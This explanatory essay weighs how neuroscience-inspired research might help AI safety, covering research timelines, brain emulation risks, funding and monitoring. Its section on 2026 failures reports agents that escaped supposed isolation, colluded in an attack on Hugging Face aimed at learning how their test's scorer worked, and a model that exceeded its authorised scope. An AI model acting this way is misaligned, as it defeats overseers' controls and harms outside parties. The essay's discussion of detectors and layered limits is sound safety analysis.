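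The time saved depends on which steps AI can speed up. Suppose a project takes four years, with two years of surgery, animal training and recording, followed by two years of analysis. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the project takes 2.2 years, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even instant analysis could only double the project's speed. Robots may eventually speed up laboratory work, but recording from volunteers will still happen in real time.

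AI is also speeding up AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If the estimate is right, neuroscience would have to double its speed just to keep pace with the change at Anthropic.

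### Work that can start now

Researchers can avoid much of the delay by choosing work that needs no new recordings:

- **Interpretability** needs access to AI models.
- **Cognitive architectures** and training on human similarity judgements need mainly behavioural data.
- **An evolutionary curriculum** needs simulated environments.
- **Some research on reward functions** can use simulated agents.

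Existing recordings are also enough to better test whether brain data make classifiers robust. Mineault and colleagues leave this work to ordinary academic laboratories, along with interpretability tools and benchmarks for human-like representations. They recommend large coordinated projects over about seven years to develop new recording devices, virtual animals and a simulation of the whole mouse cortex.

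Public neural data is less varied than its size suggests. In DANDI, a public archive, ten datasets account for more than 94% of the recording time from single neurons. Several models of neural activity have already used a large share of the open data of their type, so future models will need new recordings, access to private recordings, or better ways of combining different types of data.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

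Most brain-inspired AI research has aimed to make systems more capable. Zador and colleagues credit neuroscience with ideas behind several advances, including the first neural networks and the attention mechanism in today's language models. Advances like these can make safety harder by leaving less time to work on it.

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which recommends speeding up technologies that reduce serious risks and slowing down those that increase them. Suppose a dangerous kind of AI will arrive at the start of 2034, and a method for controlling it at the start of 2036. If a discovery brings both forward by a year, the gap is still two years and people have less time to close it. But if the discovery brings the AI forward by six months and the method by three years, the method arrives six months before the AI.

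Mineault and colleagues argue that neuroscience can improve safety without greatly increasing capabilities. The evidence is mixed. Distributional reinforcement learning and brain-tuning both made AI systems more capable. Training classifiers on mouse recordings fits the claim better, because it improved robustness rather than ordinary accuracy. Interpretability can reveal dangerous plans, but it can also help developers find and fix whatever limits a model's performance. Researchers could make the claim easier to judge by reporting how each method affects both safety and general capabilities.

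The October 2026 draft of *NeuroAI and Beyond* concentrates instead on three weaknesses of current AI: dealing with the physical world, learning after training, and using energy and data efficiently. It has one paragraph on ethics and safety, which covers the liability of robots, the manipulation of users and the difficulty of certifying systems that keep learning.

Some of the agenda's proposals would still improve safety. Zador and colleagues want robots to have withdrawal reflexes and want AI systems to represent their own uncertainty. They also propose layered control, in which lower levels with formal safety guarantees limit what a more flexible higher level can do.

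The efficiency goal is harder to judge. Training a leading model uses about 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for roughly 285,000 years. Zador and colleagues hope that within 20 years, a computer using less than a kilowatt will match today's large clusters. That would let universities study powerful AI without depending on large companies. It would also make dangerous training much harder to monitor, because it would no longer require a conspicuous data centre.

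### Emulation and what to publish

Bostrom raised a more specific worry in *Superintelligence*, that funding brain emulation could bring forward an AI less safe than the emulation itself. Researchers trying to emulate a brain will probably learn how parts of it work before they can copy the whole. Engineers could use that knowledge to build "neuromorphic" AI, which would learn somewhat like a brain but have no particular person's values. This assumes that principles from the brain would still give developers an advantage. Language models have improved mostly through scale, but a discovery about how children learn from so few examples could be very valuable.

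In their 2014 paper *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. At that rate, after a ten-year delay the same money would pay for about 54 times as many copies of an emulation.

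More tentatively, Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them. They also thought a lot depended on computer security. Open research would make emulation safer if owners can protect their computers, but it could be dangerous if computing power is easy to steal.

Steven Byrnes is wary of spreading knowledge about how the cortex learns before anyone can make AGI safe, because that knowledge would mainly help people build brain-like AGI. He encourages research on the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which could help designers give AGI good motives. This distinction is useful but imperfect, because curiosity is also an innate drive, and copying it could make an AI system much better at learning.

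### Comparing the proposals with the failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

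More robust perception would not have prevented these failures, and neither would a greater ability to cooperate, since the agents already cooperated effectively. Inferring the brain's reward functions addresses the problem in principle, because the agents pursued information about the scorer instead of doing only what the test's designers intended. But nobody has a social reward ready to install, and an agent that looks for weaknesses in a scorer might also look for weaknesses in a reward for human approval.

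Interpretability offers a more immediate response. A detector could read an agent's activity for signs that it was planning to go beyond its authorised targets, and stop it before it acted. If the detector caught 95% of such agents and raised false alarms for 1% of the others, using it once on each of the 1,200 agents would flag 665 of the 700 attackers and 5 of the 500 others.

Checking every message would be harder. There were 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 per agent. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, an innocent agent would have a 44% chance of triggering at least one alarm, so supervisors would need to combine evidence from many messages before stopping an agent. They would also need a detector that works on this kind of planning, which is different from the short deceptive answers researchers have used to test probes.

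Layered control also applies to these failures. A limit on network access can stop an agent whatever it is planning, much as a reflex pulls a hand from a hot stove without waiting for the cortex. Security engineers already use such limits without help from neuroscience. These agents were supposed to be isolated, which shows that the difficulty is in making the limits hold.

### Who funds and does the work

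The roadmap came from the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds neuroscience and ageing research. The roadmap's three lead authors were affiliated with the foundation and thank James Fickel for supporting the work. Other contributors came from universities, the Allen Institute and nonprofits such as Basis, which works on probabilistic programs, and E11 Bio, which develops barcodes for neurons. They know these methods well, but several of their recommendations would bring money to their own fields, so a funder should get an independent opinion.

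The US government funds much of the basic neuroscience. The National Science Foundation convened the workshop behind *NeuroAI and Beyond* in August 2025, with about seventy researchers and programme managers. In September 2023, the National Institutes of Health announced 11 grants through its BRAIN Initiative, worth $150 million over five years, for mapping brain connections. The initiative's annual budget then fell from $680 million in the 2023 fiscal year to $321 million in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI infrastructure is close to $1 trillion a year, about 3,000 times the initiative's 2025 budget.

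These government programmes exist mainly to understand the brain, treat disease and advance technology, so funders who want results for AI safety will probably have to pay for the safety tests themselves. Many of those tests are cheap. A large behavioural study or a further experiment with existing recordings would cost an AI company very little, but better implants and a complete mouse connectome would need funding from governments or major donors.
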